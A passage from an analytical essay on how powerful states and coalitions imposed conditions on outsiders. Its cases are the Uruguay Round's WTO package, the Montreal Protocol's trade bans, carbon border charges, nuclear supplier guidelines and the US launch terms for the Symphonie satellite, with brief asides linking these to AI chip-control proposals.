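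That was roughly the whole membership of the GATT in 1990. Few governments could consider staying behind, because the United States and the EC together bought roughly two-fifths of the world's imports in the mid-1990s (excluding trade among EC members), and no other market could have replaced them.

Because nearly everyone joined, nobody found out what the Quad would have done to a country that refused. The Quad could have raised tariffs on that country's goods but didn't have to, and its own importers would have objected. The threat was much more credible against one country than against many. Suppose ten countries each supply a tenth of America's imported shirts. If one refuses and loses its access, American shops can replace its shirts by buying a ninth more from each of the others, but if all ten refuse and lose access, the shops have no imported shirts. Developing countries could have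 weakened the threat by refusing together, but Steinberg notes that they often failed to hold common positions in this round, because a large economy could offer one member of a group a better deal on the single issue that united the group.

### What the new members accepted

Pauwelyn (2005), in *The Transformation of World Trade*, counts more than thirty WTO agreements, all but two of them binding on all 148 members at the time. Five came from the Tokyo Round codes that most developing countries had declined to sign. The rules on intellectual property, services and investment were new.

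The intellectual property agreement (TRIPS) requires patents lasting at least twenty years from filing in nearly every field of technology, including medicines. Until then, India had patented only the processes for making drugs, so a local company could sell a copy of a drug if it found another way to make it. The investment agreement bars governments from requiring foreign factories to buy local parts. The services agreement is looser, since each country lists the sectors it will open. A common system for settling disputes linked these agreements. If a country broke its patent obligations and did not correct the violation, the complaining country could win permission to raise tariffs on clothing imported from that country. India had warned against this link in 1986.

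In their 1999 World Bank paper *Implementation of the Uruguay Round Commitments*, Finger and Schuler estimated what compliance would cost a poor country. Using the costs of real projects to modernise customs offices, food and plant inspection, and intellectual property systems, they arrived at about $150 million for the three areas, more than a year's development budget for many of the poorest countries. The estimate is rough because the projects came from countries of different sizes and starting points, and because better customs offices and food inspection would be useful even without the agreement.

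Beder's *Uruguay Round Negotiations* puts the share of the world's patents held by companies based in affluent countries at about 96 per cent, so stronger patent protection was bound to send money to them. The economist Phillip McCalman estimated how much, using data on where inventors had sought patents in the late 1980s to model what those patents were worth and how much more they would earn under the new standards. The United States was the main beneficiary, while developing countries and Canada, a member of the Quad, gained considerably less from the round as a whole once these payments were counted. The World Bank later updated the estimates and put the American gain at about $19 billion a year. These figures measure transfers from users to patent owners if governments enforce the rules in full. They leave out any new inventions or investment that better protection might encourage.

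### Bargaining under rules and bargaining by power

Under its own rules, the GATT could not have imposed any of this, because its members decided by consensus and any of them could object. *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (Steinberg 2002) argues that powerful states can still get their way under such a rule. When governments bargain under the rules, each has an equal say, so a deal has to leave everyone better off, in roughly equal measure. When they bargain by power, strong states use means from outside the rules, such as the threat to close a market, and a weak state may join the consensus even though the deal leaves it worse off. In Steinberg's account, trade rounds open with bargaining under the rules and close with bargaining by power, which is when the binding law is made. Powerful states keep the consensus rule because it makes other governments reveal what they want, which helps them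 draft a package those governments will accept.

The close of the Uruguay Round fits this well, but the opening is less clear. *When the European Community's Ambassador Kissed the Malaysian Trade Minister* (1994) records that groups of smaller countries wrote the three competing drafts of the 1986 declaration, with the economic superpowers taking no direct part. But power may have played a part from the start. Beder, citing a book by Michael Ryan, reports that the United States took trade measures against South Korea and Brazil beforehand, to show that the alternative to a new round was bargaining one by one under threat of sanctions.

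A defender of the bargain would answer that developing countries received a lot in return. Since 1961 rich countries had limited imports of cotton textiles, and later of other clothing, with quotas that broke GATT rules. In the new agreement they promised to remove these quotas over ten years. The agreement also set the first general limits on farm subsidies. Average tariff cuts grew from about 20 per cent offered at Brussels to almost 40 per cent by February 1994.

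These gains were limited. The textile quotas did end on schedule in 2005, but importing countries could keep most of the important ones until the last stage. The farm agreement left countries that already subsidised farming, most of them rich, room to continue, and largely prevented others from starting. Robert Hudec, a leading scholar of GATT law, wrote in 1992, before the final tariff offers, that the developed countries were offering to meet their whole side of the bargain "simply by agreeing not to destroy the market access they already have". This understates what clothing exporters eventually got, but it accurately describes what a country with little clothing or food to export stood to receive. The Clinton administration's summary of the deal, held by the American Presidency Project, listed getting developing countries to provide "reciprocal benefits" among the objectives it had helped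 to meet.

Protection from American tariffs may have been worth more. Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 allows the president to retaliate against foreign practices that American officials judge unfair. Under the GATT, a country accused of breaking the rules could block the case against it, and Washington used this as a reason to act alone. Beder reports that Mexico, Thailand and India lost millions of dollars to such measures during the round because they would not change their intellectual property laws. From 1995, a country facing unlawful American tariffs could bring a case in the WTO. The losing government could not block the ruling until the United States disabled the WTO's appeals body by blocking the appointment of judges. The United States kept section 301, but using it in breach of the rules became more likely to have consequences.

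It is therefore hard to say whether developing countries would have adopted the patent rules anyway. Some were already changing their laws under American pressure, and many had begun to open their economies for their own reasons. Patterson and Patterson found no evidence that developing countries tried to block the draft organisation or seek major changes to it. Yet India had argued for years that patents did not belong in a trade agreement, and it agreed to discuss them only after hearing that the result might stay outside the GATT. It introduced full patents on medicines in 2005, when its transition period ran out. At least for India, the package seems to have changed both the decision to accept patent rules and the law itself. India probably lost on patents compared with the GATT of 1985, but signing may have been better than facing repeated section 301 cases, which the United States had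 made likely.

### Why the coalition could not do it again

Poorer members began trying to loosen the patent rules almost as soon as they had to apply them. The AIDS epidemic made the issue urgent, because patented treatments cost far more than most African patients or health services could pay. In November 2001 WTO ministers in Doha declared that TRIPS should not prevent governments from protecting public health, and confirmed that a government may license the production of a patented medicine without the patent owner's consent. They also gave the poorest countries until 2016 to introduce patents on medicines. TRIPS remained in force, but a further decision in 2003 allowed countries to export medicines made under such licences to countries that could not make their own.

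A new round of negotiations also began at Doha, and this time the developing countries were better organised. At the ministerial meeting in Cancún in September 2003, a group of them known as the G-20 presented its demands to Robert Zoellick, the US Trade Representative. In Lamp's retelling, Zoellick wrote the demands down and asked them to continue, then explained that in a trade negotiation they also had to say what they would give in return. Nobody answered, and Zoellick left. The conference ended without an agreement.

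Steinberg gives several reasons why the Quad could not repeat its success. Developing countries had been required to open their own markets, so they now had demands of their own. They had also learned to combine several issues into one position, which made it harder to win over a member with a concession on a single product. Finally, the EC and the United States could no longer threaten every member at once by leaving. By 2009 the EC had separate trade agreements with about 40 countries and the United States with 15, covering nearly a third of American trade. These agreements carried their own most-favoured-nation guarantees, so leaving the WTO would no longer have cut those partners off from the two largest markets.

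The success of 1995 made the next set of rules harder to adopt. Under the GATT, a few countries could write a code and go ahead without the rest. In the WTO, current practice requires every member's consent to add an agreement, even one among only some members, so the former outsiders could block new rules. Lamp argues that by bringing them in, the large economies lost most of their power to choose whom to negotiate with.

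Goldstein and Sykes (2025), in *The Perils of Institutional Rigidity*, go further and argue that the bargain eventually drove away the United States, its main author. The WTO's treaties were about seven times as long as the GATT, and losing governments could no longer block rulings, so there were far more rules to break and fewer ways to tolerate a breach quietly. After China joined in 2001, American officials wanted new rules on state-owned companies and industrial policy, but these needed China's agreement. Meanwhile, the Appellate Body, the WTO's highest panel of judges, ruled against the United States on matters its negotiators thought they had settled in their favour.

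One dispute concerned anti-dumping duties. Suppose a foreign company sells one machine for 10 dollars less than its normal price and another for 10 dollars more. On average it has charged the normal price. American officials counted the second difference as zero, so they found an average underpricing of 5 dollars and used it to justify a duty. The treaty did not mention this practice, and American negotiators had worked to keep any ban on it out of the text. The Appellate Body still ruled against it repeatedly. The Obama administration blocked the reappointment of judges it disliked, the first Trump administration blocked all appointments until the body could no longer hear cases, and the Biden administration kept blocking them. By 2025, Goldstein and Sykes write, the United States had in effect left the WTO without formally withdrawing.

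Their case is strongest on the courts, where the complaints came from both American parties and began well before Donald Trump took office. It is weaker on the advantages of the older system. The GATT was flexible in all the ways they admire, yet the United States was already imposing its own sanctions in the 1980s, partly because that flexibility let other governments block its complaints. GATT members had also worked by consensus since 1959, so the practice was not new in 1995. The loss of manufacturing jobs to Chinese competition might have turned American voters against almost any trade agreement. The patent rules have outlasted American support for the organisation that administers them, because members had by then written them into their own laws.

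## The ozone treaty: trade bans against countries that stayed out

While American officials were still working out how to leave the GATT, many of the same governments had already agreed to restrict trade with countries that refused an environmental treaty. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. These chemicals drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. The treaty first required rich members to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and later amendments required every member to stop.

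A country that stayed out of the treaty would get the same protection from ultraviolet light as members without paying for it. It might even profit from what economists call leakage, because CFC production could move there as members closed their own factories.

### What Article 4 banned

The original *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme, sets out the restrictions in stages. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-parties by January 1990, a year after the treaty took effect. Within three years they had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, and a year after the list took effect they had to stop importing those from non-parties too. Within five years they had to decide whether they could also ban goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. Experts found this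 last ban impracticable, as the economist Scott Barrett reports in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), and members never adopted it.

Members also agreed to discourage exports of CFC technology to non-members and to stop subsidising CFC plants in those countries. The 1987 text banned only developing members from exporting the chemicals to non-members, starting in 1993. The 1990 London amendment extended that ban to rich members.

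One clause let members keep importing from a non-party if their annual meeting found that the country was following the treaty's limits and had supplied data showing this. The bans therefore respected the third-state rule, because an outsider could keep its trade without consenting to any treaty obligation, although it had to act as if it had joined.

The bans also pressured existing members to accept new limits. The London amendment added more chemicals, and the Global Atmosphere Division, a government office, explained in a message that any member that did not ratify it would count as a non-party for those chemicals. Such members could also escape the ban by showing that they complied.

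### Who controlled the chemicals and the market

A few rich countries made most of the world's CFCs, and the American company DuPont alone made about a quarter. These countries were also the main buyers of products containing CFCs. The treaty could take effect only after at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986 had ratified it. When it took effect in January 1989, its members accounted for roughly four-fifths.

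The members' control over the supply of CFCs gave them less leverage than their control over access to their markets. CFCs dated from around 1930, and a country with a modest chemical industry could make its own, as India and South Korea did. But it could not replace the American and European markets for its refrigerators and cars.

### Why South Korea and India joined

South Korea joined in February 1992 and India in June. The list of banned products took effect that May, and the ban on them was due the following year, so both countries joined when exporters could already expect it. South Korea had more to fear from the ban because its economy depended on selling manufactured goods to members. It also phased out CFCs without money from the fund members had set up for developing countries, so its case is better evidence than India's that the trade ban worked.

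India sold most of its CFC products at home, so the trade ban threatened it less. Its government argued that rich countries had caused the damage and should pay for the remedy. In 1990 the treaty's members created the Multilateral Fund to cover developing countries' costs of complying. The fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million to follow if India and China joined the treaty. China joined in June 1991. Rich countries had paid in $2.27 billion by July 2007, according to Barrett. India's long insistence on the money suggests that the ban alone would not have brought India into the treaty so soon.

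Substitutes made joining cheaper for both countries. Barrett notes that the companies making CFCs were also best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one it closed. In the earlier comparison, a better substitute raises S and weakens the coalition's leverage. Here the coalition wanted outsiders to adopt the substitute, so cheaper replacements instead lowered C, the cost of obeying.

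They also make it harder to tell how much the trade ban achieved. Rich countries were planning to phase out CFCs at home, so a Korean company that wanted to keep selling refrigerators there would soon have needed a CFC-free model whether or not its government had joined. The statistical evidence is about a later stage. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022), in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, found that countries opening up to trade ratified amendments to the protocol faster. This is consistent with trade encouraging participation, but it does not separate the threat of a ban from the other effects of openness, or show what India would have done without the fund.

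### Barrett's tipping point

Barrett's explanation of the treaty's success is that a ban on trade with outsiders makes joining more attractive as more countries join. Suppose there are eleven identical countries, and trade with each of the other ten is worth 1 to each of them. Obeying the treaty costs a country 4, after counting what it gains from its own cuts. Members trade only with members, and outsiders only with outsiders. The last country to decide would face these payoffs:

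| Other countries already inside | If it joins | If it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −14 | 0 |
| 3 | −11 | −3 |
| 7 | −7 | −7 |
| 8 | −6 | −8 |
| 10 | −4 | −10 |

With three others inside, a country loses 4 from compliance and 7 in trade with outsiders if it joins, but only 3 if it stays out. Each new member improves the case for joining by 2, because it adds one trading partner inside and removes one outside. The country therefore joins when eight or more others are already inside.

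The outcome is stable only if no country joins or every country does. If every country joins, none loses any trade and the ban is never used. It is hard to get more than seven countries to join, and a minimum for ratification helps because no country has to take on the burdens of membership until enough others have committed. This is part of why the import ban appeals to people drafting other treaties, and some AI proposals borrow it.

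The threat still has to be credible. In the example, a member loses 1 for every outsider it stops trading with, so it might prefer to let the ban lapse. Barrett argues that leakage gave members a reason to enforce the ban even at some loss, because if they kept buying from an outsider, production would move there and undo their own cuts.

Barrett also writes that members never had to impose the restrictions. That fairly describes the ban on products, which was due to begin only after the main holdouts had joined. But the ban on importing the chemicals had applied since January 1990, when South Korea, India and China were still outside the treaty.

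By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined, so there were no outsiders left for Article 4's trade bans to apply to. Members could still break the rules, however. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers.

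Members used the same design in 2016 for the Kigali Amendment, which limits hydrofluorocarbons, a group of CFC substitutes that warm the climate. *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, the Institute of Directors' repost of an article by Barrett and co-authors, argues that the amendment's trade measure makes ratification in every country's interest, and cites the amendment's strong bipartisan support in the US Senate. American chemical companies that made the next generation of substitutes also wanted it ratified, so the vote is only moderate evidence of the trade measure's effect.

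### A tariff on everything

Carbon dioxide is harder to control than ozone-depleting chemicals because nearly every industry emits it. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 capped rich countries' emissions but had no trade ban. Canada ratified it, but by 2005 its emissions were 30 per cent above its target, according to Barrett. The penalty for missing a target was a deeper cut in the next period, but the offending country had to approve its own cap for that period.

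In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist Nordhaus proposed that a group of countries agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from countries that don't adopt it. He simulated 15 regions choosing whether to join, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs from zero to 10 per cent.

No region joined without a tariff. At a carbon price of $25, a 3 per cent tariff was enough to capture all the potential gains from cooperation. At $50, a 5 per cent tariff captured nearly all of them. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff did not get every region to join, and at moderate tariffs the world's average carbon price was lower than with a $50 target. Cutting emissions that far cost so much that most regions preferred to pay the tariff, and because there were few members, the tariff covered little of the non-members' trade.

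In one example, all the other rich countries have joined at $25 a ton and the United States is deciding whether to join. Joining would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out if there were no tariff, but $44.1 billion better off with a 4 per cent tariff. Most of that change comes from the $36.7 billion a year the United States would gain by taxing the remaining outsiders, a gain that would disappear if they all joined. Even without that gain, the United States would be $7.4 billion better off joining, because staying out would cost it $15.6 billion in trade.

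Nordhaus argues in *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding*, an essay for Issues in Science and Technology, that such tariffs are credible because they benefit the countries imposing them, whereas most sanctions hurt both sides. That is true of small tariffs if outsiders don't retaliate, and his model excludes retaliation. Retaliation would hurt a small club most, because much of its trade is with countries that could retaliate. Barrett had already warned that using trade restrictions to enforce a climate treaty might start a trade war if other countries thought the treaty unfair.

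In the simulated cases with a tariff, India joined 53 per cent of the time and China 63 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for the European Union. China, the world's largest emitter of carbon dioxide, and India, also one of the largest emitters, are therefore among the harder countries to bring in, even in a model that rules out retaliation.

### Europe's carbon border charge

The European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) is narrower than Nordhaus's club. It took full effect in January 2026 and covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. European producers of these goods pay for their emissions, and importers now pay a similar price for emissions abroad. The charge on each product depends on how much carbon dioxide was released in making it, so a foreign company can reduce the charge by cutting its factory's emissions, whatever its government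 does.

Suppose making a tonne of Indian steel releases two tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the European carbon price is €75 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The importer owes €150, ignoring the free allowances that European producers still receive, which reduce the charge until 2034. If the Indian producer has already paid €10 per tonne of carbon dioxide at home, the importer deducts €20. If India charged the full €75, the importer would owe nothing and India would collect the whole €150.

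That gives India a reason to price carbon, but a weaker one than the sum suggests. A domestic carbon price would also apply to steel that never goes to Europe. According to ETV Bharat's *Why Some Indian Exporters Have To Pay Europe For Carbon Emissions* (2026), about a tenth of India's $76 billion in goods exports to the EU is subject to the charge, and those exports equal 0.2 per cent of India's GDP. A steel company with several plants could also lower its charge without cutting emissions by sending Europe the steel from its cleanest plant and selling the rest elsewhere.

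### How India and China responded

India is building a carbon market while opposing the charge. Earlier in 2026 Britain agreed to recognise that market under its own border charge, which starts in January 2027. But according to Business Standard's *CBAM*, the discount will probably be small at first, because the Indian scheme is new and many smaller exporters can't document their emissions to the required standard. *EU's carbon rules enter implementation phase, putting Indian MSMEs under pressure* (Das, 2026) describes small steel exporters already facing extra costs and weaker European demand, although importers don't start buying certificates until February 2027.

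China's national carbon market opened in July 2021, the same month the European Commission proposed the border charge, so the charge did not create it. China extended the market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025. The European charge may have hastened that step, but China had planned to add heavy industry anyway.

Both governments have also fought the charge through diplomacy. In September 2026 the BRICS group, which includes India and China, condemned it as punitive and protectionist, as the Hindustan Times reports in *India to focus on predictable climate finance, technology transfer at COP31*. At the UN climate conference in November, a first draft of the final decision called on developed countries to drop such measures by the end of 2027. The conference ended without adopting a final text, mainly because of a dispute over fossil fuels, according to Infobae's *La COP31 deja pendientes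 definiciones clave para el comercio internacional* (2026).

Countries have mostly warned of retaliation rather than carried it out. India's trade minister, Piyush Goyal, said in October that European rules could invite reciprocal barriers, though his warning also concerned Europe's separate 50 per cent tariff on steel above certain quotas (EconoTimes, *India’s Goyal Warns EU Steel Rules Could Spur Trade Retaliation*, 2026). On 1 December China's commerce ministry began a month of public consultation on whether the EU's carbon border charge breaks trade agreements or discriminates against Chinese companies (Xinhua, *China seeks public opinion on EU carbon border mechanism's impact on trade*, 2026). One reason for the timing is a proposal to expand the charge from January 2028, which could add 417 products made from the materials it already covers, according to Yicai Global's *China Seeks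 Public Feedback* (2026).

In September 2026 the WTO set up a panel to hear Russia's complaint that the EU's carbon border charge discriminates between countries, exceeds the EU's agreed tariff limits and restricts imports unlawfully. Russia also argues that the EU's free allowances amount to an export subsidy, because the test for receiving them considers how much an industry trades. Down To Earth's *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO* lists India among the third parties, which can put their views to the panel without bringing a case.

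### What the shrimp case allows

The closest precedent is an American law to protect sea turtles, which drown in shrimp nets. It banned shrimp imports from countries without adequate protections, such as requiring nets with an escape hatch for turtles. The legal commentary *US – Shrimp* explains that in 1996 an American court held that the ban covered all shrimp from an uncertified country, even shrimp caught in nets with the hatch. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO.

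The United States did not contest that it was restricting trade, but relied on an exception for measures to conserve exhaustible natural resources. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body agreed that the exception covered the law, even though it was aimed at fishing outside American waters. But it ruled against the way the United States applied the law. Quimbee's *United States—Import Prohibition of Certain Shrimp and Shrimp Products* summarises the main faults. Washington had demanded essentially the same policy as its own, which left too little flexibility, and it needed to negotiate in good faith with the exporting countries.

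The United States kept the ban, began accepting programmes with comparable results and opened negotiations. Malaysia challenged the revised ban and lost in October 2001 (Pruzin 2001). The United States did not have to reach an agreement before restricting imports, so Malaysia could not block the rule by withholding consent.

Europe's charge easily meets part of this standard, because it measures each product's emissions and would not penalise a clean factory for its country's policy. It is more open to challenge on how it treats foreign climate policy, because it gives credit for a carbon price but not for other ways of cutting emissions, such as efficiency standards. A country that relies on those could argue that Europe is demanding that it adopt European policy.

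The Russian case may never settle the point, because the losing side could appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no judges, and leave the dispute unresolved. A Chinese complaint would be a greater threat to the charge, because China and the EU both belong to a substitute appeals arrangement that could produce a binding decision.

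## Nuclear exports and satellite launches: conditions on technology few could supply

Trade bans and carbon charges apply to what outsiders want to sell. In the 1960s and 1970s, a few governments set rules for what outsiders wanted to buy. They controlled nuclear technology and rockets powerful enough to launch communications satellites, and they attached conditions to both. The nuclear rules have lasted half a century, although the country that prompted them never fully complied. Buyers obeyed the satellite rule, but it was one reason Europe built its own rocket.

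### Seven suppliers agree on terms

In May 1974 India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion. Canada had supplied the reactor that produced the plutonium, and the United States had supplied heavy water, which the reactor needed. A month later the US Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy", according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014).

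The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 already required its members to sell nuclear material and equipment only under safeguards, meaning checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that none of it is used in weapons. But the treaty did not specifically cover technology, such as the know-how for enriching uranium or for reprocessing used fuel to extract plutonium. Either process can produce material for a bomb. France, a major exporter, had refused to sign the treaty, so it could take any order that stricter suppliers turned down.

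Kissinger chose a small, quiet meeting of the leading suppliers over a large public conference. The United States, Canada, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union first met in London in April 1975. They formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which is the model for some proposals to control AI chips. West Germany and Japan were unlikely to take part without France, whose diplomats did not want to join a "cartel" of nuclear haves. To bring France in, Kissinger promised that the group would decide by consensus, leave existing contracts alone and keep its meetings confidential. His advisers also noted that France's civilian nuclear programme depended on highly enriched uranium from the United States.

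The suppliers finished their guidelines that November, and the IAEA published them in 1978. Each government agreed to export the items on a "trigger list", from reactors to centrifuge technology, only if the buyer promised not to make nuclear explosives, protected the items from theft and accepted IAEA safeguards on them. The suppliers also agreed to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. The guidelines are not a treaty, and each government applies them through its own export licences.

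The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *What are the NSG Guidelines?* calls the group's export requirements "conditions of supply". A buyer that had joined neither the group nor the NPT accepted these conditions when it signed a contract and a safeguards agreement. The suppliers could therefore apply the conditions to it without breaking the third-state rule, under which a treaty cannot bind a state without its consent.

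The suppliers' main dispute was over how much inspection a buyer had to accept. Suppose a country outside the NPT has five nuclear plants and buys a sixth. Under the 1978 guidelines, inspectors would check the sixth plant and the material produced in it, but the other five could stay closed to them. Canada wanted the buyer to open all six, a condition known as full-scope safeguards. France objected that this would impose the treaty's obligations on countries that had rejected it, and Kissinger did not press for it. Jimmy Carter's administration did in 1977, but France and West Germany refused. After 1978 the group stopped meeting regularly.

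The members met again after the Gulf War, when they learned how far Iraq's secret weapons programme had advanced. In 1992 they agreed to require full-scope safeguards, and in 1993 they added the requirement to the guidelines. NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* lists two exceptions: supplies essential for the safe operation of an existing plant, and contracts made on or before 3 April 1992.

### Fuel for Tarapur

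The United States had already tried the stricter condition on India by itself. In 1963 it had agreed to supply enriched uranium for two reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai, until 1993, and India had accepted inspection of that plant. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Act of 1978, the subject of Squassoni's *Looking Back* (2008), tightened the terms for American nuclear exports. To keep receiving fuel for Tarapur, India would have to open all its nuclear plants to inspection, and it refused. In 1980 the Senate voted 48 to 46 to allow a last disputed shipment.

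In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead, and the first French delivery arrived in May 1983. France was acting for the United States rather than undercutting it. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur*, a brief arguing for a tougher American policy, describes France as the American "delegee" under the 1963 agreement. If Washington had stopped supplying fuel without a replacement, India could have argued that its own promises had lapsed too. The French deliveries kept inspectors at Tarapur, but Washington had to give up its demand to inspect all of India's other nuclear facilities.

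The earlier comparison explains India's refusal. Inspection of a civilian power station was a minor constraint on India, but inspection of every plant would have ended its option to build weapons. C therefore rose greatly, while the value of the fuel, V, stayed the same. The two reactors are small, each now rated at 160 megawatts. India would probably have refused the new condition even if no other country could have supplied the fuel.

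Spare parts were harder to replace than fuel because the reactors were an American design. When India urgently requested components, nine senators introduced *Senate Resolution 198* (1983), which noted that India had not joined the NPT.

The French arrangement ended in October 1993. By then France had joined the NPT and accepted the full-scope condition it had once blocked. According to the India Environment Portal's *France stops supply of uranium*, France hinted that it might continue supplying fuel if India signed the treaty, but India did not sign. China, still outside the suppliers' group, sold India fuel in 1995. Russia, a member of the group, did so in 2001, citing the safety exception, but Nuclear Engineering International reported that the US State Department accused Russia of violating its commitments. India therefore found three replacement suppliers in turn, though it kept Tarapur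 under inspection throughout.

Perhaps the suppliers failed because they hardly tried. The Wisconsin Project's *Stopping the Indian Bomb* argued in the 1980s that Washington was barely using the controls it had, and that it could still restrict India to peaceful uses if it acted with India's other suppliers. That was optimistic, since not every possible supplier was willing to cooperate. The Wisconsin Project also reported an allegation that China had secretly sold India heavy water without safeguards. Both governments denied it. Neither country had joined the NPT or accepted the group's guidelines, so a sale would not have broken any international obligation.

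### Brazil buys a plant and Pakistan buys parts

In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight reactors, as well as enrichment and reprocessing plants. Brazil was outside the NPT, and American officials thought the safeguards too loose. The deal made them keener to start the suppliers' group, but Kissinger's promise to France meant the guidelines would not apply to a contract already signed. Sarkar (2019), in *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978*, compares the American effort to stop such sales to whack-a-mole.

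West Germany kept the contract, and Brazil accepted inspection of what it bought. Brazil completed only one of the eight German reactors. Meanwhile, its navy secretly developed its own centrifuges, and in 1987 the government announced that it could enrich uranium. The safeguards had worked as written, but they did not cover the navy's programme, which mattered most.

Pakistan's route was harder to block. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, had worked in the Netherlands for a supplier to a European enrichment company, and took centrifuge designs home in the mid-1970s. His network then sought components abroad. The trigger list covered centrifuge technology, but not ordinary industrial goods that could also be used in a centrifuge plant. In 1978 and 1979 British officials discovered that the network was trying to buy inverters, which supply centrifuge motors with current at a precise frequency.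 The United States pressed other governments to stop specific sales, but the group did not adopt guidelines for such dual-use goods until 1992.

George Vest, the American official who handled the talks, warned Kissinger in January 1976 that the guidelines could not prevent a country from developing the technology itself. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, about two weeks after India's tests.

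### The group changes its rule for India

The George W. Bush administration wanted India as a strategic partner, partly because of China's growing power, and offered it civilian nuclear trade. A December 2006 law let the president waive several American requirements for India, and the two countries settled the text of an agreement in July 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. The suppliers' group also had to consent because its guidelines still required full-scope safeguards.

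The Nuclear Suppliers Group granted India an exemption in September 2008. In return, India promised to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, open the civilian plants to inspection and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. India put 14 of its 22 existing and planned reactors on the civilian list, some of them already under inspection, and kept the other eight closed to inspectors.

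Imported fuel soon raised reactor output. *Nuclear treaty benefits start to flow*, a post by the consulting firm Amritt, reports that in the spring of 2010, after years of low output, the two old Tarapur reactors ran at 90 and 99 per cent of capacity and one in Rajasthan reached 97 per cent. If the figures are right, the restrictions had harmed India, but not enough to change its policy.

The exemption opened Indian plants to inspection, which thirty years of pressure had failed to do. But India also got most of the trade that treaty members enjoy and kept its weapons. The exemption damaged the group less by how it dealt with India than by showing other governments that a country might get the same terms if it held out long enough and had enough to offer. China later sold Pakistan two more reactors, arguing that an agreement from before China joined the group in 2004 covered them.

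### The treaty and the American alliance

Nearly every country without nuclear weapons now lets inspectors into all its nuclear plants. The suppliers' group contributed only a little to this, because the NPT already requires it of members without nuclear weapons. The group's 1992 condition therefore added no burden for countries that had already joined the treaty.

The condition is a test only for countries outside the treaty, and few such countries with large nuclear programmes were left by then. South Africa had joined in 1991. That year Brazil and Argentina agreed to inspect each other's plants and admit the IAEA, after civilian governments had replaced military rule and their rivalry had eased. West Germany's announcement in 1990 that it would require full-scope safeguards probably gave Brazil another reason, but Brazil and Argentina had begun to reconcile well before that. India, Pakistan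 and Israel remained, and none accepted the condition.

The American alliance with South Korea provided leverage that the export rules did not. France had agreed to sell South Korea a reprocessing plant, and neither the NPT nor the suppliers' guidelines prohibited the sale under safeguards. South Korea gave up the purchase in early 1976, after American officials warned that it could endanger the alliance on which the country's defence depended. France also agreed to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant, and withdrew in 1978 under American pressure. Unlike South Korea, Pakistan kept trying and carried on with enrichment. It had no comparable American protection and faced an India that had already tested a bomb.

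The suppliers' cooperation most clearly changed the behavior of the suppliers themselves. France announced in December 1976 that it would sell no more reprocessing plants, and West Germany followed in 1977. The conditions also gained legitimacy when the NPT's members endorsed full-scope safeguards at their 1995 conference, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Many of those countries had no say in writing the rule in 1992.

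### A rocket for Symphonie

In June 1967 France and West Germany agreed to build a pair of communications satellites called Symphonie. Each could relay two television channels or several hundred telephone channels between Europe, Africa, the Middle East and the Americas, according to the CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970). By 1970 the expected cost had risen from $40 million to almost $130 million.

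A communications satellite works best in geostationary orbit, where it circles the Earth once a day and appears to stand still above one place. Reaching that orbit takes a powerful rocket. France and West Germany planned to launch their communications satellite, Symphonie, on Europa II, a European rocket with stages built separately in Britain, France and West Germany. The designers dropped one of Symphonie's three transmitting antennas to stay within the rocket's limits. The earlier Europa I had never put a satellite into orbit, and Europa II exploded soon after its launch in November 1971. Its sponsors cancelled it in April 1973. The Soviet Union could not offer a launch before 1976, so France and West Germany needed an American rocket.

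Washington wanted to protect Intelsat, an international organisation set up in 1964 to run a single satellite network for the whole world. Intelsat had to cover its own costs, while governments could subsidise a regional network that took away its customers. Most of the cost of a satellite is fixed, so if a rival took 30 per cent of the calls, Intelsat would have to charge over 40 per cent more for each remaining call to cover that fixed cost.

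The United States also had a commercial interest in Intelsat. Votes depended on investment, and the American member, Comsat, began with 61 per cent of the votes, enough to veto any decision. By the early 1970s Americans provided about half of Intelsat's capital, but the organisation spent 92 per cent of its money in the United States.

A presidential directive of 1965 barred American agencies from giving help that would significantly encourage rival networks. In October 1968 NASA offered to launch Symphonie if France and West Germany accepted that it was experimental, meaning they could use it for tests and demonstrations but not for regular commercial or government traffic (Venditti, 2019, *Europeanization of Space*). American suspicions were justified, since a French official had said earlier that year that Symphonie would carry regular traffic once testing was over. In 1969 France also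 asked how Washington would react if the satellites served Africa.

The United States had to apply its policy consistently. According to a declassified memo in the National Archives, if it launched a Canadian satellite wholly independent of Intelsat, it could not refuse the Europeans.

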